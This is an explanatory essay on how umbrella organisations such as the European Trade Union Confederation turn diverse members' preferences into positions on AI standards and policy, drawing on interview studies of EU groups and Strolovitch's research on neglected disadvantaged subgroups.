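# What gets lost when umbrella organisations represent diverse groups in decisions about AI

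## Umbrella organisations and the ways AI rule-makers ask for input

An umbrella organisation has mainly other organisations as members. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) is one. Workers join unions, unions belong to national confederations, and those confederations belong to ETUC. Many business federations, consumer bodies and coalitions of charities are structured the same way. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies often want outside views on how AI should behave and what the law should require of it. Many of those views reach them through umbrella organisations, so they get most people's views third- or fourth-hand, if at all.

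At every step, somebody has to turn many preferences into one position, ranking or text. This is called aggregation. Some preferences are lost in the process, and the questions are which ones, why, and how well anyone has measured the loss.

A member organisation is one that belongs to an umbrella organisation. Constituents are the people or firms an organisation claims to speak for, whether or not they have joined it, and they can differ greatly from its members. ETUC says in *Organisation and people* that it "represents all workers at European level", but it counts 45 million members, and Europe has several times that many workers. Bernhagen, Berkhout and colleagues (2026) describe a starker case in *Interest groups and effective substantive representation*. The German Taxpayers Federation presents itself as the voice of taxpayers, but about 60% of its members are entrepreneurs and companies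 and another 15% are freelancers, and its fiscal policy positions are consistently to the right of the average German's.

Capacity means the staff, money, time, language skills and technical knowledge needed to take part. It matters at every level, because a union with nobody to read a draft cannot comment on it.

### From a worker to a published standard

Suppose a warehouse worker in the Netherlands dislikes the software that assigns shifts at her workplace. She belongs to FNV, a Dutch union confederation. All the organisations in this example are real.

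FNV is one of the 94 national confederations, from 42 countries, that make up ETUC along with ten European industry federations. Member organisations have seats on ETUC's Executive Committee in proportion to their size, and the committee can adopt joint positions at its four meetings a year. Women and young workers also have their own committees. ETUC handles technical standards separately, as its staff explained in January 2026 in slides included in CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026). A standardisation committee of delegates from the member organisations sets the political direction at two regular meetings a year. Under it, task forces review individual standards, and one of them deals with AI.

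Of roughly 55 people in the ETUC secretariat, the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff oversee all its work on standards. Between 14 and 17 experts sit in technical committees on subjects ranging from face masks to wind turbines. ETUC joins a committee only if the standard directly affects working conditions, if it has an expert to send, and if it can afford to keep sending one for several years. Its member organisations also have limited capacity. ETUC (2020) surveyed the 50 union organisations on its standardisation committee for an evaluation of the years 2015 to 2020, and only 24 of them were active in standardisation. That count predates the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, and the figure for AI standards today could be higher or lower.

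In June 2025 JTC 21, the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that writes AI standards, put two drafts to an internal ballot. One covered risk management and the other quality management, meaning the procedures a company keeps to show that its AI systems follow the law. ETUC's AI task force met on 13 June, went through both drafts and prepared one consolidated set of comments (ETUC, 2025). The comments went to JTC 21's working group on "operational aspects", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. If the Dutch worker's complaint got this far, it had been reduced to a line in a comment on a clause.

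ETUC's experts can argue in the working group like anyone else there, but ETUC has no vote. The 34 national standards bodies vote, and ETUC does not have enough experts to send one to each. ETUC may attach a favourable or unfavourable "opinion" to a draft. Voters can see the opinion, but it does not count towards the result. On their slides, ETUC's staff called this right "nice to have", with "limited teeth".

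The formal vote on the quality management standard closed on 11 June 2026, and in July CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication as the first standard in support of the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC already call it a harmonised standard, but products that follow a European standard gain a legal presumption of conformity only once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry made after the vote, still listed EN 18286 as not harmonised.

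The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), includes its own input process. An advisory annex recommends that companies directly consult the people an AI system may affect. Where that is not possible, they should consider alternatives such as human rights organisations and others from civil society. A company that follows this advice may therefore hear from an organisation instead of the warehouse worker, as the committee did.

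### Other ways of asking

An input process is any procedure that those who make rules for AI, or train it, use to collect outside views. In a standards committee, experts from companies, public bodies and a few umbrella organisations negotiate a technical text, which national standards bodies then vote on. In a consultation or the drafting of a code of practice, firms, associations, academics and individuals answer written questions or comment on drafts, and officials or appointed experts produce a summary, a rule or a code. In a lobbying coalition, organisations agree on demands and sign them together, as 123 civil society organisations did in November 2021 with a statement setting nine goals for the AI Act. In constitution drafting, an AI company writes the principles on which it trains a model, sometimes after asking members of the public directly, and calls the document a constitution.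 In citizen deliberation, people chosen by lot meet, hear experts and write recommendations.

Renaissance Numérique's *AI Governance* (2025), a report by a French think tank, describes a citizen deliberation held during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU. The organisers sent out 16,000 invitations, drew 60 people at random and brought them together for three weekends in early 2024. The panel produced nine key messages, on topics from jobs to the environmental footprint of AI. No federation represented the participants, but they still had to combine their opinions into those nine messages. Consulting individuals directly therefore removes some of the stages but still requires aggregation.

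Anyone can answer a consultation, but Renaissance Numérique notes that the questionnaires can run to dozens of pages and require legal and technical expertise. It also notes that respondents rarely learn what officials did with their answers.

### Why officials turn to umbrella organisations

An official drafting a rule on AI at work cannot consult 45 million people individually, but she can consult ETUC, which has a broad membership and someone who has read the draft. The EU encourages officials to consult such organisations. It recognises ETUC as the only representative union organisation across all sectors at European level, according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life. Albareda (2020) points out in *Prioritizing professionals* that the EU has long stressed the importance of dealing with representative groups that involve their members. Reflecting this preference,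 more than three-quarters of the outside parties that European Commission officials described as key were groups made up of organisations or associations, according to *The representative capacity of interest groups* (Albareda and Fraussen, 2023).

Political scientists call an organisation that carries its members' preferences to policymakers a transmission belt. Officials tend to assume that the groups they consult work this way. For his doctoral thesis, *Unpacking interest groups*, Albareda Sanz (2021) interviewed a senior Commission official who had drafted a major health regulation. The official had talked to one group because its members run clinical trials, and to another because patients take part in them. Albareda Sanz observes that in such dealings, officials assume that if a group's spokesperson agrees, so does its whole membership. When he interviewed the two groups, a representative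 of the first admitted that "not all our members are always happy", and that the group often settled internal disagreements by dropping an issue or by passing on a position that only some members shared. The second group was short of staff, and basically one person had to do everything.

The metaphor therefore assumes two things, which Albareda Sanz calls member involvement and organisational capacity. Members must have a real part in forming the position, and the organisation must be able to deliver it in time and in a form that policymakers can use. Each makes the other harder to achieve, because officials want expert answers at short notice, while asking the members is slow and costs money that could have paid for an expert. ETUC's work on the AI drafts illustrates this. The task force met at most twelve days after the ballot opened, whereas the committee of delegates has two regular meetings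 a year. The committee can set a general line, but it can hardly settle comments on a draft in under a fortnight, so the detail falls to the people with the time and expertise.

Halpin (2006), in *The participatory and democratic potential and practice of interest groups*, disputed a growing consensus that groups without internal democracy are deficient. Some scholars had even suggested making minimum standards of internal democracy a condition of access to policymakers. Halpin argued that how much internal democracy we should expect from a group depends on the kind of constituency it has. Some groups represent their members, who can authorise leaders and hold them to account. Others act in solidarity with those who cannot join, such as animals or people not yet born, and it makes little sense to fault such a group for never having polled those it speaks for.

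AI standard-setting involves both representation and solidarity. Renaissance Numérique, citing the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, counts three civil society organisations in JTC 21: ETUC for workers, ANEC for consumers and the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) for the environment. It is fair to ask ETUC whether workers had a say. A river cannot have a say, so ECOS has to answer for the quality of its knowledge and arguments, and to its own member organisations. Umbrella organisations can also combine the two relations. A federation of children's charities may represent its members faithfully by consulting all of them, while the charities themselves speak for children in solidarity. Solidarity is a much weaker defence when the constituents are adults who could have joined or at least been asked.

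### What can go missing

The warehouse worker's complaint has four parts, and each can be lost separately. The issue is that software assigns the shifts. Her position might be that a manager should approve any change made at less than a day's notice. Her preference is strong enough that she would change jobs over this, but not over the canteen. Her reason is that the software doesn't take into account when the nursery closes.

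If shift software never comes up in the union, the issue is lost, along with everything that depends on raising it. Bernhagen and colleagues consider whether an issue gets raised separately, because much of politics is about whether anyone deals with a question at all. They argue that a group with little formal mandate helps democracy only if it takes up people's concerns and then gets them to policymakers.

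An umbrella organisation can also raise the issue but take a different position on it. ETUC might raise shift software and ask for an explanation of each decision, which is a reasonable demand but not what she asked for. Sometimes the process forces this change of position. In a resolution on standardisation, ETUC (2024) opposes new standards that interfere with workers' and union matters, which it thinks collective agreements and legislation handle better, but resolves to influence such standards if the work goes ahead anyway. The view that a standard should not exist is hard to express as a comment on one of its clauses, so the committee receives ETUC's second choice instead.

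Strength of preference is harder to convey than either of these, since a consolidated set of comments may not record how strongly each member felt about each line. Participation is indirect evidence of it, because people who care intensely are more willing to take on the burden of participating, a point that Albareda and Fraussen take from earlier research. But participation also depends on capacity, which makes this evidence less reliable. A large federation with a mild preference and a policy department will participate more often than a small union with a strong preference and no staff who can work in English.

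Reasons help a drafter find another solution, even though they seem like the easiest part to leave out. A committee that knows only the worker's demand for a manager's signature can just accept or reject it, but one that also knows about the nursery could require the software to take account of fixed hours, which might suit her better.

A researcher cannot identify any of these losses from the final text alone, and has to compare what constituents wanted with what the organisation passed on. In 2016, the political scientist Schnyder compared the topics that figured most in umbrella organisations' work with the priorities of their constituencies. According to Albareda and Fraussen's summary, matters of high importance to some members did not always get enough attention. ETUC has not yet told its readers enough to make this comparison for the AI standards. Its newsletter does not list who came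 to the meeting on 13 June, what they disagreed about or what they asked for.

The same newsletter describes a case in which both the original need and the final standard are recorded. In 2018 unions and employers in hairdressing noticed that no glove on the market gave hairdressers the fullest protection. They started work on a standard with the manufacturers, ETUC coordinated, and a European and international standard for hairdressers' gloves was ready in 2025. The standard matches the original need. But the record of that need comes from the organisations, not from a survey of hairdressers, and a glove is easy to agree on.

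AI makes it harder still to compare members' views with what their organisation says for them. Hardly any warehouse workers have views on the clauses of a quality management standard, though they do have views on their shifts. Translating their concerns about shifts into comments on clauses is skilled work that they might well want their union to do. The fair test is therefore whether those concerns survived, in whatever technical form, and two careful readers could disagree about that.

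A missing preference also doesn't prove that anything went wrong. If her union debated the manager's signature, heard her case and voted it down because other members liked swapping shifts at short notice, it worked as a democratic organisation should. The process failed if she never got to make her case, either because nobody asked her or because her union said nothing and the umbrella organisation took the silence for consent. In *The representative capacity of European umbrella groups*, by Albareda Sanz and Fraussen, leaders of such groups say they often treat silence this way. The published standard reads the same in either case, so finding out which one happened requires the minutes and emails from the stages in between.

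## How an umbrella organisation reaches a position

Outsiders can rarely read the minutes and emails in which an umbrella organisation settles its position, so researchers mostly ask the people who run it. Between March and December 2019, when little research of this kind existed, Albareda and Fraussen interviewed leaders of 32 groups active at EU level. They also read the groups' statutes. Twenty-three were business groups, such as the pharmaceutical industry's European federation, and nine were citizen groups, such as the European Patients' Forum. Their members were firms, charities and national associations.

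The sample probably leans towards groups that agree easily. European Commission officials had named all 32 groups as key actors in the drafting of EU laws passed in 2015 and 2016, and a group may come to an official's mind because it always has a position ready. Another 26 groups on the officials' list were invited but not interviewed. Leaders also have reason to make their organisations sound harmonious, so their admissions of conflict deserve more trust than their claims of agreement. Taking part may well be easier now than in 2019, before video meetings became routine and before AI tools could translate and summarise a draft for a member with no policy staff.

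Together, the leaders' accounts give a rough sequence. Leaders choose the issues, a few members draft a position, the secretariat circulates it, somebody settles the objections, and a board or the whole membership approves the text. Groups often merge or skip steps, and a preference can drop out at any step.

### Choosing the issues

Of the 32 leaders, 24 said that members' involvement depends on the issue. Albareda and Fraussen sort issues into three types, using a typology that the political scientist Smith published in 2000 and based on the US Chamber of Commerce, a federation of American businesses. A unifying issue affects all members in much the same way, so they can unite. A particularistic issue concerns only a few members, and the rest stay out. A controversial issue creates winners and losers among the members, who then oppose one another.

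For a federation of unions, software that assigns shifts could be a particularistic, controversial or unifying issue. It is particularistic if only the transport and retail unions have members whose hours the software sets. It is controversial if some unions want a manager to approve every late change, while others have members who like swapping shifts at short notice. It is unifying if the demand is only that workers get an explanation of how the software works, since nearly every union could support that.

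So the type depends partly on how somebody words the demand. Leaders can frame an issue so that members easily accept it, and Albareda and Fraussen suggest this is one reason members agree so readily. Taken far enough, this framing produces a lowest common denominator position, reduced to what no active member objects to.

Most of the leaders said that their group reached joint positions easily or very easily. One said that 85% of cases were easy and the other 15% difficult or very difficult. Smith had found unifying issues to be less dominant. Agreement is common partly because leaders choose issues on which they expect it. One citizen group's statutes distinguish prohibited topics, topics that might present a problem and topics that do not. A business group asks its staff to identify topics that are sensitive under competition law, which rival firms may break by discussing certain subjects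 together. The 85% therefore covers only the issues that remained after this selection and does not measure how often members disagree. Albareda Sanz and Fraussen add that the issues on which members agree may not be the most urgent ones for their profession, industry or cause.

Schnyder (2016), in *The representation of migrant and refugee interests by European umbrella organisations*, examined what such selection leaves out at the European Council on Refugees and Exiles and the European Network Against Racism. She expected problems because organisations working on migration are notoriously diverse and want different things. Both umbrella organisations did well overall, but had some difficulty representing the full range of issues their national members prioritised. This is fairly encouraging because she deliberately chose a difficult field, but the study covers only two organisations. It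 also compares them only with their national members, so it could not detect refugees' concerns that never reached those members.

Such concerns may not reach the leadership at all. Albareda and Fraussen found that members of the more informal groups do not usually bring policy issues to the leadership. Instead, the leadership identifies an issue and tells the members, some of whom respond. This suits a federation that follows EU legislation, because the secretariat in Brussels sees proposals first, but it is less suitable for the warehouse worker, because her complaint about shifts began before there was any draft law to respond to.

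### Drafting with a few members

When an issue comes up, a few members usually write the position. Some organisations have permanent working groups for this, set up under their statutes. Members with an interest in the subject join, leaders may attend every meeting, and the working group normally decides by consensus. Its text often becomes the whole organisation's position without specific authorisation from all the members, though an executive body sometimes approves it first. At one business group, only the more political issues go to the executive committee and the board.

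Other groups have no fixed procedure, and their leaders approach whichever members they think a policy will affect. The leader of one business group said the group would not send a draft to all its members if most would find it irrelevant: "You don't want to spam them either." In one citizen group, some members are extremely involved in tobacco policy but not at all in food policy.

Consulting only the members a policy affects has several advantages. Members that work on tobacco know more about it than the others, officials get better information, and nobody has to read drafts on subjects they don't follow. But somebody has to recognise which members a policy will affect, which is harder for AI than for tobacco. For example, a draft standard on quality management may affect warehouse workers whose hours are set by software, but this isn't obvious from the subject. A secretariat could reasonably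 send the draft to the members with a digital policy officer and leave out the member that represents those workers.

Twenty-five of the 32 leaders said their members had different or very different resources, and 20 said this inequality affects who gets involved. One business leader estimated that 30 to 40% of members, mostly the largest or richest, could afford to monitor all the issues and take an active part in many or all positions. This is one leader's guess about one group, but it is not far from the share of active organisations on ETUC's standardisation committee, which was just under half.

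Leaders told Albareda and Fraussen that large members dominated the internal work because they turned up, brought examples and had technical staff. One leader called this "very normal" and said that the group did not resist it. Albareda and Fraussen had also considered that large members might lobby alone while small ones lobbied through the federation, since research on lobbying coalitions suggests that rich organisations have less need of allies. Large members can dominate without anyone excluding the small ones, because a drafter with three examples from a large member and none from a small one will write a text that fits the large member's circumstances.

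Some members may have little interest in a common European position. In *Better Representation outside of Parliament?*, Kröger studied organisations working on farming, the environment and poverty, and found that they had only limited capacity or willingness to cooperate under European umbrella organisations and to represent a European interest instead of a national one. A national farming association with plenty of staff may still prefer to have them lobby its own minister.

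### Circulating the draft and counting silence

When the secretariat sends a draft to all members, many don't answer, and several groups count silence as agreement. The leader of a citizen group said that the organisation gives everyone a platform, and "if they don't engage, we consider that as approval of this". For example, if 18 of 50 members reply and all 18 are content with the draft, the leaders can report a consensus even though nearly two-thirds of the members have expressed no opinion.

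A member may pay its dues and still ignore a draft written in its name. The economist Mancur Olson gave one explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which explains why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. If lobbying succeeds, everyone with that interest benefits, including those who did nothing, so each has a reason to free-ride, which means leaving the work to others.

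The temptation to let others pay depends on how the benefit is spread. One proposed rule might cost ten firms €1 million each, while another might cost a million consumers €10 each, so €10 million is at stake in both cases. If a €300,000 campaign were certain to stop either rule, any one of the firms could pay for all of it and still save €700,000. A consumer would save only €10, so none would gain by funding the campaign alone, and a €5 contribution would make no noticeable difference to the outcome. Olson concluded that large groups need something else to make people contribute, such as compulsion or benefits that only members receive.

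The same reasoning applies inside an umbrella organisation. Commenting on a draft takes staff time, but all the members benefit from the improved position, so a small member with a modest stake may sensibly leave the work to the large ones. The leader of one citizen group said that many of its members don't participate and expect the leadership to "take care of things". If that is why they are silent, counting them as in favour does little harm, provided the active members want roughly the same things.

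But a member may also be silent because it has nobody who can read the draft, or because it has given up objecting. Albareda and Fraussen cite research showing that citizens who speak up differ from silent ones in social and economic status, and so probably in their interests. If the same is true of organisations, the silent members' agreement is the least safe to assume. The error can also compound, because a national federation that replies "we agree" may have counted its own members' silence as agreement.

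A secretariat could learn a lot by phoning five of the members that did not respond. The leaders said they did this only occasionally. One said, "I am not going to babysit anybody," and would check with members only after becoming aware of a problem. Others saw themselves as neutral receivers of whatever members sent in. None of the 32 mentioned offering incentives to draw in members that usually stay away. These accounts are the most damaging part of the study, and the most believable, because the leaders had nothing to gain by giving them.

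### Settling disagreements

Members return to the discussion when an issue is controversial. Those that stand to lose become very active to make sure the group doesn't say anything against their interests. Leaders then try to broker an agreement. One described moving the argument out of the larger group and talking to the opposing members by telephone or in person, together or separately. If the members still can't agree, the leader either deletes the point from the response or reports both views.

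Six leaders mentioned dropping an issue when members cannot agree, and others may do so without having mentioned it. A citizen group working on health has no consensus among its members on alternative medicine, "so we don't comment on that". Dropping the issue keeps the organisation together, and in that group's case it may be the only honest course. However, it gives determined members a veto, which helps whichever side benefits when officials hear nothing. It also removes the preferences that members held most strongly, since those were the ones they thought worth fighting over. An official who receives a response that omits the subject cannot tell that half the members wanted it included.

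De Bruycker, Berkhout and Hanegraaff (2019) argue in *The paradox of collective action* that forming an organisation and agreeing on a joint position are different problems. Their interviews with spokespersons of organisations active in the EU showed that citizen groups had trouble establishing themselves but found it relatively easy to take positions on policy, while the reverse was true of business associations. The citizen groups' advantage in taking positions grew when an issue attracted media attention. Olson's theory predicts that business associations face fewer problems of collective action than citizen groups, which fits the findings on forming an organisation but not those on taking positions. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Collective Action and Interest Group Formation* credits smaller groups with both less free-riding and easier consensus.

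One likely reason is that firms in the same association compete with each other. A requirement to document every AI system might be a nuisance to a company with a compliance department but a serious expense for a start-up, and the larger company may not mind the start-up's difficulty. Consumer organisations in different countries seldom gain from each other's losses.

Easy agreement could also mean that the association didn't consult its members thoroughly. An association that does will discover more disagreements, and its spokesperson will report more difficulty stating a position. A spokesperson's ease in stating a position is therefore weak evidence that the members agree with it. Berkhout, Beyers and Hanegraaff (2023), in *The Representative Potential of Interest Groups*, note that business and professional associations seem to offer their members more say than citizen groups do, citing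 Berkhout, Hanegraaff and Maloney's *Looking for 'Voice' in Business and Citizen Groups*. The wider evidence on which kind of group involves its members more is inconsistent. According to Albareda Sanz's review, one study found that farming federations had more regular contact with their members than environmental and anti-poverty groups had, another found that leaders of both economic and citizen groups were closely connected to their members, and a larger survey found that the type of group did not explain members' involvement.

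An umbrella organisation can publish the disagreement instead of dropping the issue. Four leaders, in addition to the six, mentioned positions that represent only some of the members. One had sent officials responses saying that some members thought A and others thought B. Another group had looked into adopting a majority position and stating who disagreed, which its leader said it did "very very rarely".

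Federations are understandably reluctant to publish a split, because they are useful to their members partly for being able to tell an official that a whole industry or movement wants something. But the official learns more from a published split. She finds out that there are two live options and can ask each side for its reasons, which a lowest-common-denominator text would have hidden.

Published dissent still records only the members that spoke, so silent members can easily be counted as part of the majority. Reporting the numbers would help. If the 18 replies from the 50 members in the earlier example were divided, a note could report that 12 members wanted a manager to approve late changes to shifts, six wanted only an explanation from the software, and 32 did not reply. This would be far more useful to someone drafting a rule than a statement that the federation supports transparency,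 and it would take the secretariat almost no work because it already has the replies.

### Approving the text

Most of the choices have been made before a text reaches formal approval. Organisations usually aim for consensus, but the voting rules still matter because members can foresee who would win a vote. Albareda and Fraussen found that some business groups and some citizen groups give more votes to members that pay more. One citizen group's statutes give five votes to a member that provides more than 5% of all members' contributions, three votes to a member that provides between 1% and 5%, and one vote to a member that provides less than 1%.

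Suppose such a group has 30 members. Five pay 10% of the total each, fifteen pay 3% each and ten pay 0.5% each, which makes 80 votes altogether. The five largest members, a sixth of the membership, have 25 votes (31%). The ten smallest, a third of the membership, have ten votes (12.5%). Votes are far from equal between members, but they are also far from proportional to payment, since the five largest paid half of the money and the ten smallest only 5%. A defender of the scale could argue that it keeps large members from leaving without letting them decide everything, and in this example the five largest would indeed need allies.

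Votes may matter less than board seats and funding. In *Who Governs the Business Association?*, Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026) examined American business associations, starting from a list of 2,532. Most appear to have recognisably democratic voting rules, though some allot votes in proportion to resources and some have boards that choose their own successors. But members typically pay different levels of dues, which leaves many associations dependent on a few large firms. Larger and more politically active firms are also over-represented on the boards.

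To see whether this affects what associations do, the researchers followed them before and after a firm that lobbies joined the board. Associations became more likely to lobby afterwards, but only where governance was oligarchical, meaning that a small fraction of the members dominated. The study measured whether associations lobbied, not what they lobbied for, and the associations were American business groups, so the result can only suggest what might happen in a European federation of charities. Still, it is a reason to look at an umbrella organisation's rules before deciding how much weight its position deserves.

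An umbrella organisation can also remove members altogether. Egerod and his co-authors describe how the Financial Services Roundtable, an association of large American financial firms, dropped nearly half its members in December 2017. Some members thought it had lost focus by admitting insurers, asset managers and regional banks. With about two months' notice, the board changed the by-laws to admit only banks with at least $25 billion in assets, plus Visa and Mastercard. Thirty-seven firms had to leave, among them State Farm, an insurer whose chief executive was due to become the association's next chairman. The Roundtable no longer had to reconcile what those firms wanted from financial regulation with what the banks wanted, so officials would have found it more united than before.

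### How much members need to take part

The accounts above treat low participation as a fault. One reply is that members have more influence than the more pessimistic accounts suggest. The other is that participation is the wrong way to judge some organisations.

Evidence for the members' influence comes from the survey of group leaders in eight European countries that Berkhout, Beyers and Hanegraaff analysed. They used the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice, in which a dissatisfied member can either leave or stay and try to change things. Leaders in post-communist countries, most notably Poland and Lithuania, were more likely than Western European leaders to describe their members as influential in decisions on policy positions, even though many accounts describe civil society in those countries as weak. They suggest that because more groups compete for the same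 members in Western Europe, unhappy members there can go elsewhere and groups have less need to listen. They conclude that interest groups have a meaningful potential to represent people, including in the post-communist countries.

This is again the leaders' own view of how much their members count. It also covers groups with individual members, and influence in a national association does not automatically carry over to the European federation above it. But the reasoning about exit is still relevant to umbrella organisations. *Looking for 'Voice' in Business and Citizen Groups* sets out the hypothesis that dissatisfied members demand and receive an effective voice where a group has a near-monopoly. The EU's exclusive recognition of ETUC puts it in that position. A national confederation that dislikes ETUC's comments on AI has no equivalent organisation to join, so it has good reason to argue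 from inside. Large confederations can do so, but a small one with no spare staff may find neither leaving nor arguing practical, and it will look like a contented member.

Buth (2012), in *Speak to Me Only with Thine Ayes?*, argues against using member participation to judge whether every advocacy group is representative. Many scholars had argued that these groups stop being representative as they become professional, because expert staff in Brussels take over decisions from the members. Buth examined five European environmental organisations, including WWF's European office, Greenpeace's EU unit and Climate Action Network Europe, using documents, websites and interviews with the organisations and their member groups. The five organisations based their positions on science, principles and experience on the ground, and did not claim to carry out their members' votes. Expert staff made them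 better at this. Their members expected them to have such staff, and some had joined for that reason.

Buth therefore considers separately whether a group forms its positions in an acceptable way and whether its members and supporters accept the result, which an election combines. For an environmental group, an acceptable way means getting the science right and sticking to its principles. Members and supporters can show their acceptance by staying, donating, signing petitions or volunteering. Member groups still matter under this test because they know what is happening to a particular river or bird population. Climate Action Network Europe collected that knowledge through mailing lists and telephone conferences open to all its members, although members far from Brussels had fewer chances to meet the staff in person.

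The argument, like Halpin's defence of solidarity groups, fits ECOS much better than ETUC. Buth accepts that professional staff can make a group less representative when its claim to be representative depends on its members having made the decision.

Even for cause groups, supporters' acceptance is hard to observe through an umbrella organisation. A Greenpeace supporter knows that Greenpeace works internationally, but someone who donates to a national bird charity may not know that it belongs to a European federation, so the donation can't count as approval of what the federation tells the Commission. Buth, who did not survey supporters, thinks it is still reasonable to infer approval from donations when the federation has a single cause that its members share, as BirdLife Europe does. She thinks the inference is weaker for a federation with a broad remit, such as the European Environmental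 Bureau, whose member groups often work on one narrow subject.

Olson's theory also suggests that organisations may stay in a federation without agreeing with its positions. If they join partly for benefits that only members receive, such as early news of EU legislation, their continued membership shows that they value the package as a whole. A charity could renew every year for the newsletter while disagreeing with the federation's position on AI, or without ever having read it.

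## Which subgroups advocacy organisations leave out

A member organisation can respond to every draft and still leave out some of the people it represents. A women's organisation, for example, has both rich and poor constituents. If it works mainly on the problems of professional women, the federation it belongs to will hear little about poor women, however carefully the federation consults its members.

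The political scientist Dara Strolovitch studied which subgroups advocacy organisations in the United States leave out. In 2000 she surveyed 286 national organisations that spoke for women, racial minorities and low-income people. She also interviewed officials at 40 organisations, and published the results in an article, *Do Interest Groups Represent the Disadvantaged?* (2006), and a book, *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007).

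She wanted to know how well these organisations represented disadvantaged subgroups, meaning constituents who are worse off than others in the same group, often because they face a second disadvantage. Low-income women, for example, are a disadvantaged subgroup of both women and low-income people. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the word "intersectional" for such positions in 1989, and most later studies use it.

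### Four kinds of issue

Strolovitch asked each organisation about four issues, which she describes in a later workshop paper, *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power*. A majority issue affects an organisation's constituents more or less equally. For women's organisations she chose violence against women, because in theory any woman could be a victim. An advantaged-subgroup issue mainly affects better-off constituents. An example is affirmative action in higher education (admissions policies that favour under-represented groups), which matters mostly to women who go to college. A disadvantaged-subgroup issue mainly affects worse-off constituents, and for this she chose welfare reform, which Congress passed in 1996 and which greatly affected low-income women. A universal issue affects the whole population, and she asked every organisation about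 Social Security, the federal pension programme.

The same issue can fall into different categories for different organisations, as her choices for four types of organisation show.

| Type of organisation | Majority issue | Advantaged-subgroup issue | Disadvantaged-subgroup issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | Violence against women | Affirmative action in higher education | Welfare reform |
| Economic justice | Welfare reform | Minimum wage | Public funding for reproductive health services |
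| Black | Racial profiling | Affirmative action in higher education | Welfare |
| Asian Pacific American | Hate crime | Affirmative action in government contracting | Violence against women |

"Advantaged" is a relative term. Someone on the minimum wage presumably counts as advantaged here because she has a job and many poor people don't.

### What the organisations worked on

Respondents rated their organisation's activity on each issue from 1 (not active) to 5 (very active). A large majority of organisations were significantly less active on issues affecting disadvantaged subgroups than on those affecting advantaged ones, and the gap remained after Strolovitch controlled for other factors. For instance, women's organisations and Black organisations were far more active on affirmative action in higher education than on welfare reform.

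Economic justice organisations averaged 1.16 on public funding for reproductive health services, the lowest score for any type of organisation on any of the study's 22 issues. Only eight of the 66, or 12%, had done anything about it. If the other 58 all answered 1, those eight averaged only about 2.3. Organisations devoted to reproductive rights did somewhat more about public funding, but they put far more effort into late-term abortion and the rules on whether private insurance covers abortion. Low-income women who needed publicly funded care therefore got little advocacy from either type of organisation that might have taken up their problem.

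*Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?*, Strolovitch's summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, reports that advocacy groups seldom go to court but were substantially more likely to do so on behalf of advantaged subgroups. The groups were somewhat more likely to work in coalitions on disadvantaged subgroups' issues, but they put less energy into those coalitions than into others.

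When an advocacy organisation drops an issue, there may be no obvious other group to take it up. In an essay for the US Social Science Research Council, Strolovitch cites a count of nearly 12,000 organisations with representatives in Washington. More than a third represented corporations, while those speaking for women, people of colour and LGBT people together made up 3.8%.

### Common concerns and narrow ones

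Most of the officials Strolovitch interviewed sincerely wanted to represent their disadvantaged constituents. But they described these constituents' issues as narrow (particularistic, in Smith's terms) and advantaged constituents' issues as though they affected nearly everyone (unifying). An organisation that tries to focus on its members' common concerns can therefore neglect its poorest constituents without deciding to.

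Officials also often assumed that another organisation would deal with the neglected issue, or that their own work on other issues would indirectly help the people affected. The executive director of one economic justice organisation said it had done nothing on public funding for abortion and other reproductive health services because "our focus has been on economic questions". But for a woman with little money, whether she has to pay for such care herself is an economic question. Another director said that when his organisation was active on the issue, it just signed on to "other people's stuff".

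The interviews can't show that describing the issues this way caused the neglect. An official who had ignored an issue for other reasons might also call it narrow when an academic asked about it. The descriptions may still do harm, because new staff who hear that an issue belongs to someone else have little reason to take it up.

### Could something else explain it?

Strolovitch found good evidence against the most innocent explanation, that organisations work on whatever affects the most people. She asked respondents what share of their constituents each issue affected, and the gap appeared even where the disadvantaged subgroup's issue affected more people. Issues of advantaged subgroups received considerable attention however few people they affected. The evidence is stronger because officials tended to play down the reach of disadvantaged subgroups' issues.

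Money is harder to rule out as an explanation. Organisations may favour the constituents who donate and pay dues, and the groups in Strolovitch's survey had little to spare. Fewer than a third employed legal staff, compared with three-quarters of interest groups generally in a survey from the 1980s. Scarcity explains why an organisation has to neglect something, but not why the poorest constituents lose out most often. Dependence on donors might explain that. Nonprofit Quarterly's *In Whose Interest* reports a survey in which national advocacy groups that emphasised material issues such as hunger, jobs and poverty were less likely than others to make money a primary requirement of membership. This could be because paying members pull an agenda towards their own concerns, but the results were inconclusive, and groups working on hunger may just avoid charging people who cannot pay.

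Organisations may also prefer issues on which they can win. The director who said that his focus was economic wanted the Democratic Party to offer a populist economic programme that would persuade white men to "vote their pocketbook". He thought this was the only way to defend liberal positions on matters like abortion. Strolovitch treats his answer as a failure to see abortion funding as an economic issue, but it reads at least as much like a calculation about how to win. However, organisations also worked on affirmative action, even though it was not a safe cause at the time. Californians voted in 1996 to ban it in their public universities.

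In a second survey, in 2007, respondents were far more likely to say that disadvantaged subgroups' issues had become harder to pursue since 2000 than that other issues had. Difficulty is therefore probably part of the explanation, although officials who had done little would also give it as an excuse.

The study also used only one issue of each kind for each type of organisation, so a low score could reflect something peculiar to that issue. This is a particular problem with public funding for abortion, because an anti-poverty organisation may have members who oppose abortion on moral grounds, and organisations often drop controversial issues to stay together. The 1.16 is best read as an extreme case. The general finding is more reliable because it held across all the types of organisation in the study, whose disadvantaged-subgroup issues included welfare and violence against women.

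### Studies since then

The political scientist Kathleen Marchetti found a similar pattern in state politics. For *How interest group advocacy is shaped by state policy environments* (2015), she surveyed 204 advocacy groups in 14 states about their agendas for the 2010–2011 legislative year and classified each issue by whom it would mainly affect. State-funded childcare, for example, would mostly help low-income mothers and their families. Most groups had no issue that mainly concerned people with more than one disadvantage, and few had two or more such issues. In a later review, *Intersectional Advocacy and Policymaking Across US States* (2019), she concluded that people with several disadvantages are less likely than others to have state or national groups representing them.

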